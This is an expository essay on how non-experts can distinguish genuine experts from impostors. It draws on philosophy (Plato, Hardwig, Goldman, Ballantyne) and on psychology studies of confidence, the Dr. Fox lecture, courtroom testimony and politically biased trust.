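# How a Non-Expert Can Tell a Genuine Expert from a Confident Impostor

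## The problem of judging an expert from outside

Nearly everyone relies on specialists whose work they cannot check. A patient cannot repeat the doctor's diagnosis, and few car owners could say whether the engine needed the repair. Some of the people who offer such services know their field and some do not, and a layperson, someone without expert knowledge of the field, has to tell them apart. Philosophers discuss this problem in social epistemology, the study of how people come to know things through other people. Psychologists have studied which features people actually use to judge a speaker, and theorists have built formal models in which the same judge evaluates an expert and a pretender.

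The problem goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927). Critias defines temperance as knowledge of what one knows and does not know, and Socrates asks whether someone with that knowledge could tell a real doctor from a pretender. If people could tell the difference, Socrates says, they would leave each craft to those who understood it, and households and cities would run without error.

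His answer is no, because only a doctor can test a doctor. Medicine differs from other kinds of knowledge by its subject, health and disease, so anyone testing a doctor has to look at cases of illness and ask whether what the doctor says about them is true and whether what the doctor does about them is right. Nobody can settle either question without knowing medicine, so a non-doctor cannot tell someone who knows it from someone who "pretends or thinks he does".

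The doubtful step in Socrates' argument is the claim that only a doctor can judge what doctors say and do. This is plausible for what they say but less so for what they do, since a person with no medical training can see that a fever has gone. Still, the fever might have gone anyway, and working out whether the treatment cured it may take medical knowledge. This problem is more serious in some fields than in others.

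Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" if it produces results that an average adult can judge, such as a car that would not start this morning and now does. In a "subtle" field, outsiders have no such test. Nguyen says he cannot tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. Outsiders can still get some evidence about a subtle field if it is linked to an obvious one. They cannot assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and outsiders can see that reactors run. Nguyen calls a field with neither a test nor a link a cognitive island. There, Plato's conclusion holds more or less in full: "You already have to be an expert to find the experts." Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely candidates. People who start with mistaken views in such a field will tend to pick advisers who share those mistakes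 and therefore confirm them.

### Hardwig and blind trust

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the modern version of this problem in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He starts from things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He believes them because he has good reasons to think that somebody else has good reasons to believe them. A layperson in this position may be unable to carry out the expert's inquiry, weigh its results or even understand them. Hardwig concludes that the layperson is also badly placed to judge whether someone is an expert at all. Good questions will expose a few quacks, "but only the more obvious ones". A patient would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion that a doctor is incompetent.

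The natural next step is to ask other doctors, which Hardwig allows. But the patient then relies on the second doctor's judgment of the first, which lengthens the chain of reliance without ending the patient's dependence on doctors.

Hardwig still doesn't recommend thinking for oneself. He argues that someone who tried to be independent about everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs, and that a layperson who picks a lesser expert over a greater one still gets a better opinion than his or her own. This is a fair argument about choosing between a good cardiologist and a mediocre one, but it doesn't cover an impostor, whose advice may well be worse than none. Hardwig concedes that careful laypeople will sometimes fall for "phony or mistaken claims to expertise".

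In a later paper (1991), Hardwig described this kind of trust as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that Hardwig first called it "at least partially blind" and then dropped the qualifier. The qualifier matters because wholly blind trust would give laypeople no rational grounds for preferring a surgeon to a con artist. If their trust is only partly blind, they have some grounds, and one can ask what they are and how strong they are.

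Hardwig (1985) accepts that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that someone is an expert, but denies that those reasons are evidence for what the expert says. He argues that the case for a claim gets no stronger when an outsider learns that an expert has evidence for it. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replies that a good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons should count as evidence too. Almassi seems right as far as the outsider is concerned. The total evidence in the world stays the same, but the outsider did not have that evidence, and learning that a competent person has examined it should change what the outsider expects to be true.

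### Goldman's version of the problem

Most later writers on the subject respond to Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper. Goldman considers only intellectual experts, not people such as violinists and billiards players, whose skill is in performance. By his definition, an expert in a field must have more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. The expert must also hold a substantial body of truths by an absolute standard, because avoiding a few popular errors in a field where everybody is ignorant doesn't make someone an expert. Finally, the expert must have the skills to use this knowledge to answer new questions. Goldman also accepts a weaker sense of the word, for people who know the evidence and the literature thoroughly but are wrong on the field's main questions.

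He separates all this from reputation. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, rightly or not. Grundmann, in a later chapter also called *Experts*, adds that reputation is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise, since unrecognized geniuses lack the reputation and successful charlatans have it. An impostor is anyone who claims expertise without having it, including people who make the claim in good faith.

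Philosophers have criticized defining experts by the truth of their beliefs. Hardwig had already avoided doing so because often nobody, including other experts, can say whose view is true, whereas people can usually find out who has done sustained and relevant inquiry. Grundmann raises a different worry. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician friend who immediately answers whatever he asks. Max can therefore produce true answers to nearly any mathematical question, but he is plainly not a mathematician. A layperson who put questions to Max and later checked the answers would find them correct, and would be right to rely on them for as long as the friend kept answering.

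Fileva argues in *What Do Experts Know?* that even a correct definition of expertise does little to help people outside a field identify its experts, because they mostly have no way to tell whether someone meets the definition's conditions.

Goldman therefore asks what a layperson, whom he calls a novice, can observe. He is most interested in the novice/two-expert problem, in which two people who both claim expertise give incompatible answers. Levy (2024) observes that experts, or people who appear to be experts, give conflicting advice all too often. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none trusted enough to help choose between the two claimants. Some philosophers, such as Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a hearer has some reason to believe what any speaker says, even without information about the speaker. That principle does not help here, since nobody can believe two people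 who contradict each other.

Information about the speakers does help. Goldman describes someone resting in a parked car with eyes closed, who hears a voice nearby naming the make and color of each passing car. Believing the voice is reasonable until the listener looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Similarly, a juror who did not see a crime can find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was really there and how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman's answer to Plato is that checking whether a person was in a position to know something can be much easier than checking the thing itself.

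Judging an intellectual expert is harder than judging an eyewitness, because the novice cannot check much of what the expert says. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field and the novice cannot tell whether it is true, either because the vocabulary is unfamiliar or because the novice understands the words but has no means of checking them. An exoteric statement is one that the novice can check, now or later. Most of the steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, and the novice usually cannot tell whether they support the conclusion either. A statement can change from esoteric to exoteric, as a forecast does when the predicted day arrives.

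Goldman then names five sources of evidence that a novice might still use:

- the arguments the rivals give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other claimed experts
- appraisals by people who judge experts, including the credentials they award
- the rivals' interests and biases
- the rivals' track records

He does not claim that the list is complete, and he expects track records to be the most useful evidence. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems when, for instance, those who agree are only repeating one another. He concludes that the novice's position is often daunting but not always hopeless.

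Goldman mostly asks which of two people deserves more belief, while Plato asks whether one person is a doctor at all. A layperson can answer Goldman's question correctly and still trust a quack, because both people may be quacks. Answering Plato's question requires judging how likely it is that a given claimant is genuine.

### Whom the layperson may be facing

Plato's phrase about the man who "pretends or thinks he does" covers two kinds of impostor. The first is a knowing fraud, whose lies can show when the dates on a résumé conflict or the university has no record of them. The second is incompetent but sincere. Fileva gives the example of a "holistic" healer whose patients credit the healer with a knowledge of disease that the healer lacks. Such a person may believe every word, so a layperson who looks for signs of dishonesty will find none.

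Linus Pauling was a brilliant chemist who won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against atomic weapons. He later asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold, but researchers ran studies and did not find these effects. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) uses his case to introduce the idea of trespassing, in which an expert in one field passes judgment in another where he or she lacks competence. Trespassers are neither impostors nor experts on the question at hand, and they are hard for a layperson to recognize because the credentials a layperson would think to check are real, though earned for something else. Ballantyne finds the same pattern in Plato's *Apology*, where Socrates reports that skilled Athenians, having succeeded at their own crafts, thought themselves wise about the most important matters too.

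An expert can also trespass outside their field within a single sentence. Fileva, writing in April 2020, considers the epidemiologists who recommended lockdowns. They knew how infections spread, but whether a lockdown was a good idea overall also depended on its economic costs, its effects on people who live alone, and how to weigh these against one another. Epidemiologists have no special training in those questions. A layperson who heard only "the experts recommend it" could not have seen where their expertise ended.

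Finally, an expert may know the field but have something to gain from a particular answer. Such an expert need not be lying. Goldman mentions the witness whom defense lawyers hire repeatedly for the same kind of lawsuit, and whose reputation depends on strong testimony today. Hardwig argues that such suspicions should weigh more with laypeople than with colleagues, because colleagues can test a biased expert's argument on its merits, while a layperson can only accept it or not. The categories also overlap. As Ballantyne notes, the manufacturers of vitamin C tablets funded Pauling's campaign.

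Even a genuine expert with no ulterior motive can be wrong. Ballantyne's example is Isaac Newton, who was an expert on the physics of his day, though many of his views were mistaken. One false answer is therefore weak evidence that somebody is an impostor.

### What a cue is worth

A cue is any observable feature that a layperson takes as a sign of expertise: a fluent manner, a diploma on the wall, a technical vocabulary. Its value as evidence depends on how common it is among both experts and impostors, though people often consider only the experts. The likelihood ratio compares the two groups by dividing the share of genuine experts who show the cue by the share of impostors who show it. Goldman uses a ratio of this kind, from a standard probability rule called Bayes' theorem, to work out how much an expert's belief in a claim should raise a novice's confidence in it. The ratio works just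 as well for judging whether the speaker is an expert.

Suppose that one claimant in four is a genuine expert, and that 90% of experts and 60% of impostors show some cue. Among 400 claimants, 90 of the 100 experts and 180 of the 300 impostors show it, so a third of the 270 people with the cue are genuine. Although nearly every expert has the cue, seeing it only raises the chance that a claimant is genuine from 25% to 33%, because experts are just 1.5 times as likely as impostors to show it.

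Another cue might be shown by only 50% of experts and 5% of impostors. In the same crowd, 50 experts and 15 impostors would show it, so 77% of the people showing it would be experts. Although half of the experts lack this cue, it is far more useful than the previous one because experts are 10 times as likely as impostors to show it.

| Experts who show the cue | Impostors who show it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being genuine, cue present | Chance of being genuine, cue absent |
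| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 33% | 8% |
| 50% | 5% | 10 | 77% | 15% |
| 50% | 25% | 2 | 40% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 25% | 25% |

As the right-hand column shows, a near-universal cue is better for ruling people out than for ruling them in. Someone who lacks a feature that 90% of experts have is probably not an expert.

The bottom three rows of the table follow a single cue as impostors learn to copy it, while the share of experts who show it stays at half. When a quarter of impostors show the cue, the chance that someone showing it is an expert drops from 77% to 40%. When half of them do, the cue no longer helps tell experts from impostors. If impostors come to show it more often than experts do, which is possible when their living depends on it, the cue becomes evidence against the person who shows it.

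How quickly a sign of expertise becomes unreliable depends mainly on how hard it is to copy. A white coat is easy to get, but ten years of repairing engines for the same neighbors is hard to fake, because the only practical way to do it is to learn to repair engines. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argues that demeanor is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. There was such a market in the days of the sophists, the paid teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece, and there is one now in courts where each side hires and coaches its own witnesses. Impostors have the same reason to copy any other sign that laypeople are known to reward.

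Weak cues can add up. If a claimant shows five cues, each 1.5 times as common among experts as among impostors, and the cues are independent within both groups, the ratios multiply to about 7.6 and the chance that the claimant is an expert rises from 25% to 72%. But cues are seldom independent. Someone who has taken lessons in sounding authoritative has probably acquired the posture, vocabulary and steady voice together, so a layperson who treats these as three separate pieces of evidence overcounts them.

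Two of the numbers in these calculations are hard to find. The first is the proportion of claimants who are genuine experts. Goldman wrote in *How Can You Spot the Experts?* (2021) that many people who claim expertise "are not the real thing", but how many will differ between, say, airline pilots and sellers of cancer cures. If half of the claimants are genuine, a cue with a ratio of 1.5 gives a 60% chance that a claimant who shows it is an expert, compared with 33% in the earlier calculation. The second number is the ratio itself. To learn that 60% of impostors show a cue, somebody must already have sorted a group of claimants into experts and impostors without using that cue. Plato's difficulty therefore applies to measuring the cue as well, and psychologists get around it by asking people questions whose answers are already known.

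## Confidence, fluency and satisfying explanations

Sounding sure takes almost no effort, and listeners respond to it strongly. Going along with whoever sounds surest can be sensible for a listener who knows less, if people mostly sound sure when they know what they are talking about. Psychologists call this rule of thumb the confidence heuristic.

### Following the surer speaker

*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the rule with two friends choosing a restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both places and told her that the Thai one is much better. Ben has no such information. Both would rather eat together than apart, so Ben should take Ava's firmer tone as a sign that she knows more, even if she never mentions her sister.

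A made-up example shows what Ben gains by following Ava. Suppose he has a faint preference after all and is 60% sure the Italian restaurant is better, while Ava is 90% sure the Thai one is. They got their information separately, and each is right as often as those figures imply. Ava's information favors the Thai restaurant by 9 to 1 and Ben's favors the Italian one by 1.5 to 1, so the combined odds are 6 to 1 for the Thai restaurant, and they choose correctly about 86% of the time by following Ava. Now suppose Ava is just guessing and always says she is 90% sure, whatever she has heard. Her opinion is then uninformative, and Ben makes the wrong choice 60% of the time by following her.

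The rule therefore works only if speakers know how reliable their information is and report it honestly. Thomas and McFadyen, who first modelled the heuristic mathematically, assumed that a social norm leads people to do this and that speaker and listener want the same outcome. Pulford and colleagues point out that a customer has no reason to be moved by a used-car dealer who is sure that the car will last five more years. The same applies to a fraud selling medical advice. The rule also fails with a sincere impostor, who feels certain without good grounds.

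Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic in conditions that suit it. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs, separated by a low partition. Both partners had the same nine photographs of faces, and each had a police-style computer likeness of a culprit that the other could not see. On the critical trials, one partner's likeness closely resembled one of the photographs and the other's resembled none of them much. The partners talked for up to two minutes and then each picked a face. They earned 40p each for agreeing on the right face, 20p for agreeing on a wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed.

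The partner with the good likeness got their way on 61% of trials and the partner with the poor one on 32%. In a pilot study, people who saw the poor likenesses and consulted nobody picked the right face 7% of the time. Students who saw the same likenesses picked it 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner.

Students could discuss much about the faces besides how sure they were, so the researchers had students compare the sizes of geometric shapes instead. With 82 students, the better-informed partner now prevailed on 86% of trials and the other on 8%. A third experiment with 78 students gave nearly the same result whether partners talked face to face or typed from separate rooms, so tone of voice and gesture were evidently not essential. Timing seems to have mattered more, since students with strong evidence were the first to suggest an answer on 73% of trials.

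Students who often suggested an answer first also tended to get their way when their evidence was weak, as did those who scored high on a measure of dominance. Anyone can learn to speak up early and, unlike these students, an impostor has a reason to mislead others.

### What happens when listeners can check

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. When a well-calibrated person makes claims with 70% confidence, about 70% of them turn out true. The other adviser was overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, their impression of how often each adviser had been right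 also shifted with the adviser's confidence.

In experiments reported in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) had participants choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. Once participants could see how well each witness's confidence matched the facts, they favored the well-calibrated one. The researchers think people presume that confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about that speaker.

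Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the two sets of results differed because mistakes were easier to see in one than in the other. They asked participants to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, showed them a fictional adviser's estimate, and let them revise their guesses. Accurate guesses earned lottery tickets for a $100 prize. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident and, independently, either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five.

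In the main experiment, with 377 people, the researchers also varied whether participants could find out if the adviser had been right. Some learned this after every photograph, some could buy the information for one lottery ticket, and the rest never learned it. The table shows how far participants moved from their first guess toward the adviser's estimate, where 0 means no movement and 1 means adopting the estimate.

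| Information on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free, after every photograph | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Available for a fee | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the top row is small enough to be due to chance. People in that row moved farther toward an accurate adviser (0.82) than toward an inaccurate one (0.53). People who never got feedback moved equally far toward both. They rated a confident adviser as less credible than participants who had seen a confident adviser be right did, but they moved just as far toward the adviser's estimates.

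Only 44% of the people who could pay for feedback ever did. When the adviser sounded unsure, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% when the adviser sounded sure. Confidence therefore helped bad advisers in two ways, because people moved further toward the advice and fewer of them checked it. Those who bought feedback moved equally far toward the advice of confident and unconfident advisers, but they may have been more skeptical to begin with.

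When feedback was free, unjustified confidence backfired. Participants gave an adviser who was always wrong an average credibility rating of 2.4 if the adviser was confident and 3.0 if not. Accurate advisers got over 4 whether they sounded sure or not. Good calibration alone is also not enough to show expertise. Someone who says "I'm only 30% sure" and is usually wrong is well calibrated but not an expert, though their doubts may help others judge when not to rely on them.

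Even without learning whether predictions came true, a listener might learn something from how an adviser's confidence varies. Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, sometimes even if their average confidence was lower. This makes sense, since someone who knows a field should know which of its questions are hard. But an impostor can vary confidence at random, and only a listener who learns the outcomes will notice that the sure predictions fail as often as the unsure ones.

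Palmeira and Heath also found that people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers, tended to take high confidence as a sign of incompetence unless certainty seemed justified. Price and Stone had found a hint of the reverse, that students who enjoy thinking were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. The findings may differ because enjoying thinking and distrusting one's first answer are different traits.

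Confidence is also better evidence when the speaker loses something by being confidently wrong. Suppose that sounding sure earns an adviser an extra $100 per client, but each confident mistake costs $500 in refunds and lost business. An expert who is right 90% of the time expects to lose $50 per client to mistakes, leaving a gain of $50. A pretender who is right half the time expects to lose $250, and would do better to sound less sure. If a mistake costs only $100, both profit from sounding sure, so their confidence doesn't help the client tell them apart.

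According to *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023), overconfidence usually damages a speaker's reputation. That matters much more to a mechanic with regular customers than to someone who sells a seminar in a different city each weekend. The risk also doesn't deter sincere impostors, because they don't expect to be wrong, so a loss of reputation can only expose them afterward.

### The Dr. Fox lecture

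In many fields an audience gets no feedback, and a speaker can offer a whole performance instead of a bare estimate. The best-known demonstration took place in 1970, at a course for American university teachers in the health professions. The organizers introduced an actor as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behavior. The actor, who knew nothing about the subject, lectured for an hour on "Mathematical game theory as applied to physician education" and answered questions for another half hour. His script came from a popular article on game theory, which the researchers had filled with invented terms, contradictions and faulty reasoning.

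Significance magazine reports that the listeners asked many questions and were satisfied with the replies. The researchers, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly, then showed a film of the lecture to two more groups. Armstrong (1980) puts the total audience at 55, including psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers, and says none of them realized the talk was nonsense. They rated it very favorably. In 1973 Naftulin and his colleagues concluded that a lively speaker could give an audience the illusion of having learned.

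The evidence for this was thin. The study had no control group, and the questionnaire allowed only yes-or-no answers. Nine people even said they had read Dr. Fox's publications, according to Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*. People who answer yes to that question may be inclined to answer yes to others. The original form also did not ask listeners whether they had learned anything, although the study's conclusion was about learning.

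Ware and a colleague, Reed Williams, followed up with better-designed experiments, which Strømsø (2016) describes in *Forførende entusiasme*, a Norwegian review of this research. They filmed an actor lecturing on a medical topic in either an enthusiastic or a flat style, covering many, some or few of the relevant points. Students then rated the lecturer and took a test. When the delivery was flat, lectures with more content got better ratings. When it was enthusiastic, students rated thin lectures as highly as full ones. But enthusiasm wasn't merely a trick, because students also learned more from the enthusiastic lecturer.

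Marsh and Ware (1982) later reanalyzed these data and split the students' ratings into several components. The lecturer's enthusiasm mainly affected how enthusiastic he seemed, and content affected how knowledgeable he seemed. Only content mattered for students who expected a reward for doing well on the test, while enthusiasm influenced the ratings of those who expected none. A layperson with something at stake may therefore be less easily swayed by enthusiasm than the original audience was.

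Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several groups of students. The favorable ratings reappeared, even when the researchers dropped the introduction of Fox as a world authority, reversed the wording of the questions or warned students against simply agreeing. But when they asked students directly whether they had learned anything, most said no. Kurtz reports that almost all said no, while Strømsø finds that about 30% thought they had learned something, a substantial minority for a lecture with no content.

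Students who had studied game theory told the researchers that the talk was entertaining but meaningless. The others, having learned nothing, could have concluded instead that Fox was brilliant and the subject was beyond them. The feeling of having learned nothing is therefore weak protection against an impostor.

Even people who cite a famous study may not have seen the original material. Kurtz describes a survey of 70 authors who had cited the 1973 article. Of the 48 who replied, five had watched the film. Babad had also cited the article without watching the film, and says that seeing it changed his mind about the research.

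### Clear explanations in court

Jurors often have to decide how much an expert witness knows, and they seldom get any feedback. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, ran three studies in which 1,853 online participants acted as jurors and read about a murder trial based on a real case. An expert testified that DNA from the victim's car door handle matched the defendant. Participants then gave a verdict and rated, on seven-point scales, the witness's expertise and how satisfying they found the explanation.

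The first two studies kept the explanation the same but varied whether the witness had a bachelor's degree or a doctorate, and whether the witness had processed the DNA. A doctorate raised perceived expertise a little but had no reliable effect on verdicts. Satisfaction with the explanation was a much stronger predictor. It accounted for about half of the variation in ratings of general expertise, and each additional point of satisfaction went with 88% higher odds of a guilty vote in the first study and 53% higher odds in the second. These are correlations, however, and participants who already liked the witness may have given high marks for everything.

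Only the third study, with 738 participants, tested cause and effect. The researchers rewrote the testimony in a casual, hesitant style, with "like" scattered through it, but kept the evidence, the conclusion and roughly the same length. Average satisfaction fell only slightly, from 6.06 to 5.67, and perceived expertise fell by about a third of a point. Because the researchers changed clarity, fluency and confidence together, it is unclear which of them mattered.

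The change in style had no detectable overall effect on verdicts. Gittings and colleagues did find an indirect path, in which the clearer version raised perceived expertise and participants who saw the witness as more expert convicted more often. The link between perceived expertise and convictions is again a correlation. The safest conclusion is that a polished explanation makes a witness look more expert, but its effect on verdicts is small or uncertain.

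Jurors may be right to react this way, since people who understand DNA analysis probably explain it more clearly, on average, than people who don't. The experiment didn't test this, because it included no impostor. However, an actor who had memorized the clear version would have earned the higher rating too. Goldman has the same worry about witnesses who answer an opponent quickly and smoothly. Their ease may come from having thought through the objections or from coaching.

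Gittings and colleagues advise lawyers to hire experts who can communicate well with jurors. This is sensible for a lawyer, but hiring this way is also how the market for demeanor that Scott Brewer described does harm. If each side picks its witness from a dozen qualified candidates partly for clarity and poise, jurors will see two clear and poised witnesses who disagree. Demeanor can't help them choose, and they may not realize that the lawyers selected the witnesses for it.

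### Displays of intellectual virtue

A layperson could try to judge a claimed expert's character rather than their manner. The philosopher David Matheson has proposed asking whether the person takes opposing views seriously and admits past mistakes. Someone who does neither will have trouble correcting errors, and recognizing that a person is dismissive seems to require no technical knowledge.

Non-experts can easily outdo experts at appearing open-minded. A promoter of conspiracy theories can offer to debate any scientist, refuse to take official accounts for granted and urge listeners to think for themselves. This suggests that the speaker has no agenda, even if the speaker then presents evidence for only one conclusion. Creationists who challenge biologists to a debate also make any biologist who declines look closed-minded. Neil Levy calls such displays intellectual virtue signaling.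 His main example is the non-expert who posts long, contrarian opinions on social media about one subject after another, and so appears clever, brave and independent.

Genuine experts often do badly by the same standard. Many refuse to debate creationists and advise others to refuse. They accept most of what they know about their own field on other people's word, and they ask the public to trust scientists, while the conspiracy theorist says to do your own research. These habits are mostly good. A biologist who reopened the case for evolution whenever someone asked would get little else done, and a chemist who insisted on repeating every published experiment would struggle to get funding and would discover very little.

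One reply is that this misunderstands the virtues. An open-minded person only has to consider somewhat plausible alternatives, and an independent thinker can rely on others if he or she chooses them well. That seems right, but it doesn't help the layperson much. Whether an expert dismissed an idea too quickly depends on how plausible the idea was, and judging that takes knowledge of the field.

It is unclear how often impostors outdo experts at seeming open-minded, since the argument rests mainly on examples such as conspiracy theories and creationism, where promoters want a large audience. In those fields, showy open-mindedness may well be more common among impostors than among experts, which would make it a reason for distrust. It would be a stretch to apply this to electricians. Some displays of open-mindedness are also harder to fake than others. Anyone can claim to question everything,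 but a doctor who tells a patient that an earlier diagnosis was wrong gives up some credibility, and the patient can check the admission against the records.

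## What people respond to when they trust a speaker

A patient who says "I trust my doctor" may mean that the doctor knows medicine, tells the truth or wants patients to get well. People tend to judge these qualities together, so they can trust a speaker highly even when the speaker's ability is low. Patients of the "holistic" healer in Fileva's example may be right that the healer is honest and kind but wrong that the treatment works.

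### The parts of trust

Aristotle held that a persuasive speaker needs practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, started from a similar division and built a questionnaire that measures each part, the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory. People place an expert on a seven-point scale between opposites such as "competent" and "incompetent". To see which pairs of opposites belong together, the researchers had 237 people read an invented blog post by a scientist who was testing a drug for mental performance, and then rate the scientist on 18 pairs. The answers formed three groups. After a second round with 345 students, the researchers kept 14 pairs, listed here by their positive ends:

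- expertise: competent, intelligent, well educated, professional, experienced, qualified
- integrity: sincere, honest, just, fair
- benevolence: moral, ethical, responsible, considerate

The groups overlap. Among the students, ratings of expertise had a correlation of 0.63 with ratings of integrity and 0.52 with ratings of benevolence. (A correlation of 0 means that knowing one rating doesn't help to predict the other, and 1 means that the two rise in perfect step.)

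The researchers then asked 137 people to read a short post on neurology and rate six men who might have written it. The six were a leading professor, four research neurologists, and a third-semester medical student who also worked in catering. The table shows their average scores, where 7 is the best.

| Possible author | Expertise | Integrity | Benevolence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading professor | 6.37 | 4.99 | 5.01 |
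| Medical student | 3.80 | 4.62 | 4.45 |
| Neurologist who publishes all his data | 5.90 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Neurologist who reportedly withheld contrary findings | 4.75 | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| Neurologist who wants his work to help patients | 5.91 | 5.67 | 5.87 |
| Neurologist accused of putting profit before drug safety | 4.74 | 2.41 | 1.88 |

Participants thought the student knew far less than the professor but was almost as honest. People would presumably think a con man with a pleasant manner was similarly honest.

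Character also affected how expert the neurologists seemed. The one who withheld findings was rated more than a point lower for expertise than the one who published everything, although both did research at a university. This is partly reasonable, since "professional" is one of the expertise items and hiding results is unprofessional. Expertise had less effect on how good their character seemed. Replacing the student with the professor raised ratings of expertise by 2.57 points, but integrity by only 0.37 and benevolence by 0.56. The study included no neurologist whose character was left open, so it is unclear whether good character made a neurologist seem more expert or bad character made him seem less so. An impostor would benefit from seeming decent only in the first case.

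### With no opinion at stake

In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) compared what people say they look for in an expert with what influences their judgments. They first asked 208 Americans, spread evenly across the political spectrum, how relevant 18 attributes were for identifying an expert. Each person answered for three of six topics: abortion, homelessness, police brutality, nutrition, skincare and stock investments.

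Participants rated personal experience and intelligence among the most relevant attributes, along with moral character, financial incentives and public reputation. Years of education, a relevant degree and awards from peers came next. Some attributes mattered for a single topic, such as an adviser's wealth for stocks and looks for skincare. Participants didn't rate an expert's politics as highly relevant, though they gave it more weight on topics they saw as politicized.

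In the second study, 498 participants read short biographies of invented experts, one for each topic. The researchers varied seven features of the biographies at random and independently, so one expert might have a relevant degree from an obscure college and another an irrelevant degree from an Ivy League university. This design, called a conjoint experiment, let them compare all the experts who had a feature with all those who lacked it, and so measure how much trust the feature added.

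| Feature of the expert | Gain in trust, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| Many years of research on the topic | 0.54 |
| Relevant degree | 0.53 |
| Recognition from other scientists | 0.41 |
| Personal experience of the topic | 0.16 |
| Ivy League degree | 0.11 |
| Large public following | 0.09 |

A gain of 0.54 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings are spread) puts the average long-serving researcher above about 70% of the newcomers. If the effects of the three weakest cues add up, an expert who has all of them gains 0.36, less than recognition from other scientists adds by itself. So when people have no opinion to defend, they mostly favor the features they should, especially relevant training and long experience.

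Personal experience raised trust much less than the first group's answers would suggest. People's judgment also lapsed on particular topics. When an adviser spoke about stocks, being a self-made multimillionaire raised trust as much as having a degree in finance rather than classics, although people can also get rich by luck.

The study's findings about which cues people prefer are encouraging, but participants had no reason to doubt the biographies. A fraud can write "twenty years of research" as easily as an expert can, and the study did not test whether anyone would check such a claim.

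They also found what they call a "spillover" effect. When a biography mentioned a relevant degree, participants thought the expert had studied the topic for longer, attended a more prestigious institution and received more public recognition, regardless of what the biography said about those things. Some of this is reasonable to infer, since people with one mark of success often have others. But a layperson who then treats the impression of long experience as further evidence is counting the degree twice.

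### When the expert takes a side

For their third study, Güngör and colleagues chose abortion, a topic on which most people already had an opinion. They recruited 1,776 people, about half pro-choice and half pro-life, and showed them a Wikipedia-style page about someone who had written a best-selling book on the subject. In one version, the author had a medical degree, had done research since graduating and had written two earlier books. In the other, the author had a mechanical engineering degree, had worked at a consulting company for ten years and had taken up the subject only three years before the best seller. The page described the author as pro-life or pro-choice, or didn't mention the author's view.

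The author's view accounted for about 20% of the variation in trust, and the author's qualifications for about 7.5%. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted an unqualified engineer who shared their view about one point more than a qualified medical researcher who held the opposite view (5.05 versus 4.01). When they didn't know the author's view, they trusted the medical researcher about one point more than the engineer (4.92 versus 3.98).

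Participants still noticed qualifications. The medical researcher's advantage over the engineer was about as large whether or not the author agreed with the participant. People with strong moral convictions about abortion distinguished more sharply between allies and opponents than others did, but they were no worse at telling the qualified author from the unqualified one. The bias toward allies was about equally strong on both sides of the debate.

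The spillover reappeared, with participants thinking that an author who agreed with them had spent more time on the subject and had a more relevant academic background. An engineering degree is no more relevant to abortion when the engineer shares the reader's opinion. These effects were much smaller than the effect on trust itself, but because of them, someone can sincerely say "I trust her because of her background" when the trust may have come from agreement.

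This may help explain why the people in the first study gave politics so little weight. They may not have known how much it influences them, or they may have wanted to seem unbiased. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not ask participants in the third study to explain their ratings.

It is sometimes reasonable to put more trust in people who agree with you. Suppose a person is justifiably 80% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question. An expert who is right 90% of the time will agree with this person 74% of the time, while an impostor who guesses will agree half the time. Agreement is then about 1.5 times as common among experts as among impostors, which makes it a weak cue. But if the person's own opinion is no better than a coin toss, as with Goldman's novice, experts and impostors will agree with it equally often, and agreement is no evidence of expertise.

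The participants gave agreement far more weight than this. It raised their trust in the engineer about as much as a medical degree and a longer research career would have. Opinions about abortion are also largely moral, so the topic may be one of Nguyen's cognitive islands, where choosing advisers by agreement is especially risky.

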